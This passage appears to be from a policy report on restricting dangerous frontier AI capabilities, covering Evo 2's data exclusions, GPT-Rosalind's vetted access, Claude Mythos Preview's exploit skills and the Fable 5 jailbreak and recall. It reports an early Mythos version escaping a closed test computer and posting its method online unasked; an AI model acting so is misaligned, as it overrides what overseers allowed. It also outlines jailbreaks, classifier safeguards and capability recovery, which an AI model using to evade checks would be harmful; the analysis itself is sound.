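Google set, applied and enforced its own thresholds for Argon, and it earns money from the model's release. Even an honest company in that position has many small chances to favor itself without appearing to break a rule, such as when it decides which attacker to consider, when to stop trying to elicit the model's capabilities, or how much doubt to tolerate.

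Outsiders can check when a developer publishes its safety documents. In 2025 Google published its safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model to the public. Fortune reported that a governance expert called the document "meager" and "worrisome", and that the delay appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government.

With Argon, the report came out on the day of the public release and covered far more. This was a clear improvement, but the report still came 13 days after Google began giving Fairwind members a version without cyber guardrails, and even longer after employees began using the model, which they did before it was announced. Outsiders therefore could not examine Google's reasoning before either group had access.

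The companies have answers to this criticism. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls the safety of frontier models "a global public good" and presents its rules as the company's current understanding, which implies that they will change. Google also used outside testers in all three fields of misuse. Anthropic (2025) went further in a trial report on the danger that Opus 4 might sabotage its developer's work. It asked METR and an internal team that challenges its safety claims to review the argument, and it published both reviews. However, the company redacted some of the text and chose an easy case, since it had already determined that Opus 4 did not cross the AI research threshold that would make such a report necessary.

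Anthropic's decision on Opus 4's biology risk is better evidence that a company can choose what is inconvenient for it. The trial result was below the company's own limit, but it added protections anyway. Those protections were manageable and the launch went ahead, so the decision is weak evidence of what a company would do if the same doubt meant cancelling a product.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law lets companies choose their own thresholds, so a developer does not break it by setting a threshold too high.

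## Leaving out or limiting biological capability

After the biology findings of 2025, developers put filters and monitoring around general models that still contained the relevant knowledge. Makers of specialized biology models have tried two other approaches. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, built the genome model Evo 2 with several partners, left a large class of viruses out of its training data, and then published the model for anyone to use. OpenAI instead made GPT-Rosalind stronger at biology than its ordinary models and offered it only to organizations it had vetted.

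### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2 predicts the next letter of a genetic sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. It was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other forms of life. Scientists can use it to estimate whether a mutation is harmful or to write new sequences. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues announced the model in February 2025 in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, and published its weights, code and training data.

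The Evo 2 team left out of the model's training data every virus that infects eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. This removed the viruses of humans, livestock, crops and fungi. Bacteriophages stayed in because they infect only bacteria. The team had made the same exclusion in an earlier model, Evo 1, and outside experts had still warned that people might misuse the model. For Evo 2, the team worked with those experts on the exclusions and on safety tests, though no regulator required the exclusions, the tests or the consultation.

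The Evo 2 team planned to publish the model's weights, so it had to decide before training what data to leave out. It then checked that leaving out the data had limited the model. Evo 2 predicted the excluded viruses' sequences poorly, and its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When testers tried to make it complete one of these proteins, the results were close to random.

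The makers also warned that further training might undo the exclusion. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested that warning in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. Two of the six researchers had worked on Evo 2. The team measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options left at each step. DNA has four letters, so blind guessing gives a perplexity of 4 and perfect prediction gives 1. On a set of human viruses, the smaller version of Evo 2 had a median perplexity of 3.83, barely better than guessing.

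Further training restored part of the missing ability, but the evidence is mixed. On viruses absent from the new training data, the improvement over a control model was not statistically significant. On another prediction task, the retrained model did better than chance but clearly worse than an existing specialized tool. Black and colleagues did not test whether the model could write viral sequences, and they used a shortened version of the model, which may understate what the full one could do. They also withheld some details of their method and share their code only on request, which is close to what the US advisory board had wanted for the bird flu papers.

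### What filtering costs and how long it lasts

The usual precaution for open biology models is data filtering, which means leaving material out of the training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed viral sequences and sequences from pathogens and toxins that the US government lists as dangerous.

Genomes are fairly easy to filter because databases record which organism each one came from, but text is harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes keyword filters and automated classifiers that pick out documents on weapons or similar subjects. A broad filter removes material that doctors and vaccine researchers need, while a narrow one can leave a dangerous capability in place, because a model may work out a harmful step by combining harmless facts. A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

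Studies of language models have been fairly encouraging about how durable filtering is, including two from 2025 cited by Roland and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered open-weight models resisted attempts to restore the removed knowledge, and Anthropic researchers found filtering highly effective at removing harmful information about weapons.

Roland's team trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters and found that filtering set larger models further back on the removed subjects. This is probably because a small model mostly learns how language works, which it can pick up from any text, while a large one goes on to learn the subject itself. Performance on everything else hardly changed. However, the attempts to restore the removed knowledge used only a small, fixed amount of data, and Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or computing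 power could partly recover it.

Together with the Evo 2 result, this suggests that filtering makes restoring a capability harder but doesn't prevent it. How much harder depends largely on how easy the excluded data are to obtain, and the data excluded from Evo 2 were public.

The exclusion can block only so much legitimate research, because a vaccine laboratory with the data and the skill can train Evo 2 on the viruses it studies. Training an open model further is normal practice. Arc's own researchers trained Evo 2 on bacteriophage genomes before using it to design working phages, according to the Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year. But anything that makes further training easier for the vaccine laboratory also makes it easier for an attacker.

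### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

A filtered model is the same for every user. A developer that wants to offer virology knowledge to only some customers has to train two models, and each additional combination of subjects requires another training run. Modular pretraining is meant to produce all the combinations from one run. Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, published their method, GRAM, in July 2026.

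Language models process text in layers, and each layer has a large block of parameters that does much of the work. GRAM adds a small module beside that block for each sensitive subject. Someone first labels the training text by subject, and the labels then control which parameters learn from it:

- When the model reads virology text, the general block and the virology module work together. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the general parameters only about half the time, so most of the specialized knowledge collects in the module.
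- When the model reads general text, training adjusts the general parameters. About a fifth of the time it also turns on one of the modules at random, which teaches the general part to work with or without them.

After training, the developer can turn any module on or off.

The researchers first tried this on children's stories, using a model with 26 million parameters and four removable story topics. They scored each model against an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on a topic means the model predicts those stories only as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. With the module for stories about deadlines turned off, GRAM scored 0.61 on them, while a model trained without any such stories scored 0.65. Both scores are well above zero because a model trained on other stories can predict much of any new one. Removing virology likewise leaves whatever the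 model can infer from general biology.

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. About 1% of their training text covered four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The researchers compared ways of producing five versions of the model, one with none of these subjects and four with one each.

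| Method | Training compute for five versions | Models to store | After a short attempt to restore a subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 5 times an ordinary run | 5 | Resists recovery |
| Removable modules (GRAM) | 1 ordinary run | 1, slightly larger | Resists about as well as filtering |
| Unlearning after training | 1 ordinary run | 5 | Most of the knowledge returns |

Unlearning does poorly because the model has already learned the subject, and the method mostly suppresses that knowledge. GRAM and filtering instead limit how much the general parameters learn about the subject.

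Another method, which trains small add-ons for a finished model, did about as well as GRAM when only one subject was on. Unlike GRAM, it got worse when several were on together. GRAM's four modules can each be on or off, so one training run gives 16 combinations.

GRAM's most useful advantage may be that it tolerates bad labels, since no developer can label trillions of words perfectly. With the labels removed from half the training text, filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, while GRAM scored 0.60. A filter lets every unlabeled virology paper through as ordinary text. In GRAM, once a module has begun to specialize, it seems to absorb most of what the model learns from similar text, labeled or not.

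The method is still some way from use in a product. Nobody has shown that it works at frontier scale, or that the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tests measured how well models predicted text about virology, not how well they would help someone in a laboratory. Some subjects may also overlap too much to separate by any method.

GRAM could also help with open releases, since a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, someone still has to decide which users get access to the virology module.

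### GPT-Rosalind's approved users

OpenAI already makes decisions of that kind. On April 16, 2026, it launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery, genomics and related research. Early customers included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported the launch along with researchers' warnings that people could misuse biological AI models to help design dangerous pathogens.

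OpenAI chose the criteria and reviews the applications. According to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an organization must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules and oversight against misuse, and keep the model in a secure environment. The application form, *Request access*, also asks for controls against misuse by the organization's own staff and for a named person responsible for safety. The person applying must pass a government ID check. The form mentions that a refused applicant may qualify later but does not mention an appeal.

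OpenAI vets the organization, and the organization then decides which of its scientists have a legitimate need. A careless organization could therefore give access to scientists who have no such need, even if OpenAI vetted it carefully.

That matters more for this model than for most, because the vetting is its main protection. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers the June version, explains that the company trained it to answer sophisticated biology questions that the general GPT-5.5 model refuses. It should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. For this model, OpenAI does not run the automated monitors that block unsafe answers to the public in real time. It looks for signs of misuse afterwards and can narrow or revoke a customer's access.

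OpenAI rated the June version High in biology and chemistry but below Critical, and its Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards. For one of the tests behind the rating, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves and planted errors in them. The model had to find the errors, with three questions per procedure. Another test measured marginal risk more directly by comparing the model's DNA designs with those of a free tool. The model won well under 80% of the time, the rate at which OpenAI would have been concerned.

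GPT-Rosalind, the restricted model, matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all of these tests except virology troubleshooting. On some, it did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model that uses about ten times as much computing per answer. OpenAI had not specifically trained GPT-Rosalind on virology or on making biological threats, so the danger OpenAI is limiting probably comes less from extra knowledge of viruses than from how readily the model answers expert questions.

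Its benefits to scientists are moderate. On questions about experiments from working laboratories, the June version scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. A researcher without access misses that improvement and, perhaps more importantly, gets refusals from the general model that a competing researcher with approval does not.

OpenAI widened access several times in 2026. Tarre reported the June expansion, and OpenAI announced the others.

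| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| April 16 | Qualified enterprise customers in the United States |
| May 29 | Vetted biodefense developers and US government partners |
| June | Eligible organizations worldwide, as a research preview |
| September 11 | End of the preview, with published prices from October 5 |
| October 15 | Sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories |

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* justified the May change on the grounds that frontier AI should favor people who work to prevent and detect outbreaks. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, described the June version as better at medicinal chemistry and laboratory troubleshooting. By the end of October, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists four new biology tests, one involving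 coronaviruses, in place of two older ones.

### Lost research and unequal access

One objection scientists make to these limits is that they take an ability away from everyone, which is truer of Evo 2's exclusion than of the other model's limits. Black and colleagues, who favor stronger safeguards, concede that limiting what such models can do with viruses may slow vaccine design, and that speed matters most during an epidemic. They don't estimate how long the delay would be.

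The loss to legitimate researchers from exclusion may be small for now. Specialized tools often outperform large general biology models on work with viruses, as the existing tool did in Black's comparison, so a virologist without Evo 2 has alternatives. An attacker has many of the same alternatives, so exclusion also prevents less harm. The arguments for and against exclusion therefore depend on what later models can do, and the case for it gets stronger if one general model begins to replace many specialized tools.

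GPT-Rosalind's limits raise the question of fairness. Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Rosalind* (2026) reported complaints from academic laboratories and overseas biotech teams. Doolpa is a minor technology site and the report is thin, but the launch rules did shut out foreign companies for about seven weeks. OpenAI introduced sponsored access for academics six months after the launch, with *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. The security requirements also favor large companies, such as drug makers, that already have compliance staff and managed accounts. A university group of six people may have neither, however harmless its research. OpenAI softened the effect by giving everyone a free plugin that connects its general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

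Unequal access is easier to fix than an ability left out of a model, because OpenAI can approve another laboratory at any time. In 2012 no US agency was willing to run a similar system for sharing the bird flu details with approved readers. OpenAI can cut off a customer's access, which is impossible once a reader has a paper. But OpenAI earns money from the customers it approves, and a laboratory it rejects can appeal only to OpenAI.

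The biosecurity case rests partly on attackers being able to tolerate a much less reliable model than vaccine developers can. As Black and colleagues point out, a vaccine that fails does more damage than a weapon that fails. A partly restored Evo 2 might be useless to a vaccine developer but still give an attacker designs to try. The attacker would need skill and money to build and test each design, but poor performance on scientific benchmarks doesn't by itself show that a model is safe.

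Some researchers would rather limit the data than the models. More than 100 have endorsed a framework that would treat certain infectious-disease data like sensitive health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Approved scientists could keep working with the data, and it would be harder for others to train an open model on data its developers had left out. The controls could not remove data already on the internet, so they would mainly protect data that laboratories have not yet published. Someone would also have to decide who in many countries could receive the data, which was the obstacle with the bird flu papers.

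## Claude Mythos Preview and access for chosen defenders

On April 7, 2026, nine days before OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind to vetted laboratories, Anthropic similarly restricted access to a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave access to 11 named organizations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

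No rule required Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview. The company wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026) that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy had no formal danger level for hacking, and Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risk remained low for the dangers it did cover. Its staff judged the model too dangerous to release based on what it did in testing. They had been using it internally since February 24, six weeks before the announcement.

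### What the model could do

An attacker needs both a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program, and an exploit, which is a working method of using that flaw to break in. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding vulnerabilities but hardly ever exploited them successfully. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names Claude Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits as one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting access to the model.

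The first three rows below come from Anthropic and the last two from the UK government's AISI, which tested an early version.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing 1,507 known flaws from a description | 83% | 67% |
| Exploiting flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 181 of 250 attempts | 2 of several hundred |
| Taking full control of programs, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source code | 10 programs | None |
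| Average progress in a 32-step network attack | 22 steps | 16 steps |
| Completing that attack | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |

The Firefox result is the most striking, but the test was easier than a real attack. The models started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, and they worked on a test copy without some of the browser's defenses, including the sandbox that contains a compromised page. Nearly all the successful attempts used the same two bugs, so the 181 exploits are better evidence that Mythos Preview can exploit a bug reliably than that it can exploit many different bugs. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

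In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also tested the model on real software. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Starting from public records of known Linux flaws, the model also built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine, in under a day and for less than $2,000.

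Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This matters most for marginal risk, because it suggests that the model could help people who could not otherwise carry out an attack. But it is an anecdote, which is much weaker evidence than a controlled trial.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level problems, which no model could solve before April 2025. The networks it attacked had no active defenders, and it was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed a 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation,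 which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit building. It estimated that the version Anthropic's partners received was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organizations had also started spending far more on searching for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

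### The case for a head start

Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, but a defender who finds one first can remove it permanently. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to see what breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. Anthropic expects AI to eventually favor defenders too, but it worries about the period before then, when a model can write an exploit in a day and a repair still takes weeks to reach users. Giving defenders the model first is meant to shorten that period.

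The idea has a name, differential access, and predates Mythos Preview. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, set it out in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). A developer would choose among three approaches depending on how dangerous an ability is:

- promote access to low-risk abilities, so that defenders take them up quickly
- manage access to riskier ones, with different levels for different users
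- deny access to the most dangerous ones by default

Even under the proposal's strictest approach, some defenders would get access, because they have to prepare for attackers who will later have the same ability. The developer would also consider how important each defender is and how well it could use and protect the model.

Anthropic's plan was close to the strict end, and OpenAI's was nearer the middle. According to Anti-Abuse (2026), a minor site, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 publicly with safeguards, and its Daybreak program gives defenders a specialized version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which started in February 2026, lets individual security workers verify their identity and lets companies apply for whole teams. Google later used its Fairwind program for a short version of the same arrangement.

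A jailbreak could unlock hacking help from the public GPT-5.5, but people outside Project Glasswing could not jailbreak Mythos Preview because they had no access to it. Anthropic's restriction also kept the model's ordinary coding and research skills from everyone else, including people doing harmless work. Anthropic said it could not offer such a model widely until it had better safeguards, which it planned to try first on a less dangerous model.

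Anthropic relied mainly on vetting its partners. The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work, and automated monitors checked for three kinds of request but did not block them. These ranged from routine searches for flaws to work on computer worms, which has almost no innocent use. For a public release, Anthropic planned to block work on worms and most exploit development.

A head start like this helps only if it lasts long enough and defenders use it to make repairs. The chosen recipients also have to be the right ones, and access has to stay with them.

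### How long the lead lasted

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was faster. By May, GPT-5.5 had matched the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's 32-step attack, completing it in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI considers the partners' version much better at building exploits, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was a few weeks on the AISI attack and some months on exploit building. But OpenAI put safeguards on its model, so attackers did not get unrestricted use of it.

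Open-weight models matter more here because nobody can keep them from attackers. In October, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models in hacking. Project Glasswing had been running for about that long, so defenders had a head start of roughly half a year.

That is not long for software repair. Anthropic gives maintainers up to 90 days to fix a flaw, then waits up to 45 more before publishing the details so that users can update. The full cycle can take about four and a half months. A flaw that needed all of that time had to reach its maintainer within about the first seven weeks to complete the cycle before open models caught up.

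### How much software defenders repaired

Companies that could fix their own code did well. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found less than a tenth as many in version 148. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22 reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of them. The Glasswing figures count every flaw found, whether or not it has been fixed.

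By the same date, however, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers, and they had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws on its public dashboard, which covers all its models and every level of severity. It had reported 5,087 of them, and maintainers had patched 629, which is 12% of those reported and less than 2% of all the possible flaws. Users are protected only after they install the patches. About two months earlier, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had recorded 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches. Between the two counts, Anthropic's models found about 57 new possible flaws for every flaw patched.

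Claude Mythos Preview produces findings faster than people can handle them. To spare maintainers false alarms, Anthropic has outside security firms check some findings before it reports them, but it sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without that check. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% of them as real.

The number of dangerous flaws is less certain. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that hired experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. But when Garrity compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' own, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but Anthropic's own figures from May also show a gap. Of 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated serious, reviewers confirmed 62% as serious. The backlog is therefore less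 alarming than the headline numbers, but it still contains thousands of real problems.

A flaw on Anthropic's private list is no more dangerous than it was before the model found it, as long as the list stays private and nobody else finds the flaw. Neither is guaranteed, and attackers can rediscover flaws just as defenders can. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. According to VulnCheck, the security startup AISLE also found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic's report.

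### The leak on the first day

A handful of people in a private Discord chat got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's account as summarized in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices and guessed where the model was located online. Two weeks later they were reportedly still using it, though not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the intrusion had affected its own systems (Tech Brew, 2026).

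David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and said a leak "was bound to happen". He also concluded that China must already have the model, which is speculation. But the number of people with access is a problem for any scheme of this kind, because every added defender brings in more staff and contractors who might let someone else in.

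As far as anyone has reported, the group accessed the model as a service and did not obtain its weights. That is a much smaller failure than a theft of the weights would have been, because Anthropic could still cut the group off once it identified them. The slow discovery is more worrying, because the first public account of the intrusion came from the intruders' side even though Anthropic monitored use of the model.

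The model itself was another possible source of leaks. In one internal test, a researcher posing as a user told an early version to escape from a closed test computer and send a message. It did, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic had not seen behavior this severe from the final version.

### Who received the model

Anthropic chose who received access. All 11 partners it named in April are based in the United States. It later consulted the US government, its existing partners and open-source maintainers about who should get access next, but no outside body approved the list.

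| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos model |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff |
| April 7 | 11 named partners and more than 40 others |
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations, based in over 15 countries |
| October 6 | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access |

The June group added power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic looked for organizations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to protect the most people with a few hundred licenses, but it puts small countries at a disadvantage. An electricity company that serves 10 million people falls far below that figure, even if an attack on it would black out a whole country. Most countries had no partner after the June expansion.

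Small organizations were in a similar position. A local hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but it gets no help with software its own staff wrote or with installing updates quickly. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need the best cyber tools, but in June it had about 200 partners. The October program should help because it lets security teams apply for the level of access that suits their work, but a hospital with no security team is unlikely to apply.

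Some omissions were harder to defend. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect US civilian networks, reportedly lacked access to the model while the Discord group had it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, had access, though Anthropic had not named it as a recipient. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was then calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and trying to cut it off.

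### Use by the NSA for attack

The NSA used Mythos for defensive work, first on its own systems and then to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that, according to a US official, the model had found flaws in classified government systems during an authorized test.

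The Financial Times then reported that the NSA was also using Mythos for offensive operations. According to The Decoder's summary, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model, which could help the NSA break into networks in China or Iran. TechRepublic, however, describes the agency as only beginning to explore offensive use, and TechSpot notes that nobody has established whether it used the model in live campaigns.

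If the report is right, it is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic told the public. The system card describes the model as available to a limited number of partners "for defensive cybersecurity purposes only". The NSA may have had separate terms, and Anthropic's published objections to military use concerned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, not spying on foreign networks. Even so, an agency that wants to break in through a flaw has a reason to keep quiet about it, while Project Glasswing depends on people reporting flaws so that someone can fix them. Foreign governments that Anthropic asks to trust the program will also wonder whether defense or spying takes priority.

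### Publicity, smaller models and private power

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the program "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", though OpenAI was selling a competing product.

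Anthropic had an answer to the complaint about trust. For many unpatched flaws, it published a hash, a short code computed from the full report. When Anthropic later releases the report, anyone can recompute the code and check that Anthropic had that report when it published the hash. This shows that the finding existed, but not that the flaw was serious. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed 202.

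Schneier's doubts about a large advance in finding flaws are well supported, since Epoch AI could not establish one either. But the claim that Anthropic's announcement was pure publicity is wrong about exploits, because AISI and academic benchmarks independently showed that the model had improved at developing them.

AISLE raised a more technical objection, reporting that even some small open models could recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. If so, withholding Mythos Preview kept less from attackers than Anthropic implied. But recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, and neither produces an exploit. Anthropic agreed with part of the objection. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the publicly available Opus 4.6 had found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked, and they urged defenders to start with public models.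 AISLE's result weakens the case for restricting a tool that finds flaws but leaves mostly intact the case for restricting one that exploits them.

The objection about private power is the hardest to answer with a test. For several months one company, Anthropic, decided which banks, utilities and governments could use a tool it considered important to national security. It had commercial ties to some of the organizations with access. Its launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Security companies with access, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, gained an advantage over smaller rivals without it.

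Anthropic could reply that somebody had to choose quickly and no public body was ready to. In April it suggested that an independent organization, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over this kind of security work, but in October it was still using its own Cyber Verification Program to decide who qualified.

But its control had limits. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to the successor model, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed restrictions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

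## Two US government actions against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing the restrictions under which parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. The department thought Anthropic had made two powerful models too easy to misuse. Three months earlier, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a security risk because the company would not let the armed forces use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

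### The release and recall of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

Fable's main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation for dangerous requests. When they detect one about hacking or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable. Other safeguards limited Fable's help with AI research. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the filter would reach only low-risk material. Even so, at least 95% of early sessions ran entirely on Fable, according to Anthropic figures that Fortune (2026) reported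 at the launch.

The US government, the UK's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking help. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) conceded that somebody probably would eventually, and noted that the company had said so at launch.

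Fable was available for three days before the government intervened.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells the US treasury secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
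| June 26 | The department clears Mythos 5 for a list of US organizations |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable and reported it to Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's frontier models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so a false alarm would have hurt Amazon too.

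At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. on June 12 the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) puts the shutdown a day later, perhaps because it was already June 13 in London.

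The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic also says that the government explicitly approved Fable's release. Earlier, another source close to the company had said only that Anthropic announced its plans to officials several times and they did not object. Neither side has published anything that settles whether officials approved the release or only did not object to it.

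Relations between Anthropic and the government were poor before Amazon called. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that were to receive Mythos, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. The company then added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one recipient, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut that company off when the government asked. News reports suggested that the company was SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the *Washington Post*, write that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

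### A narrow flaw in a dangerous model

Anthropic defended Fable with a marginal-risk argument. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried could write the same demonstration. The eight included Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, Amazon's method gave an attacker only what was already available elsewhere.

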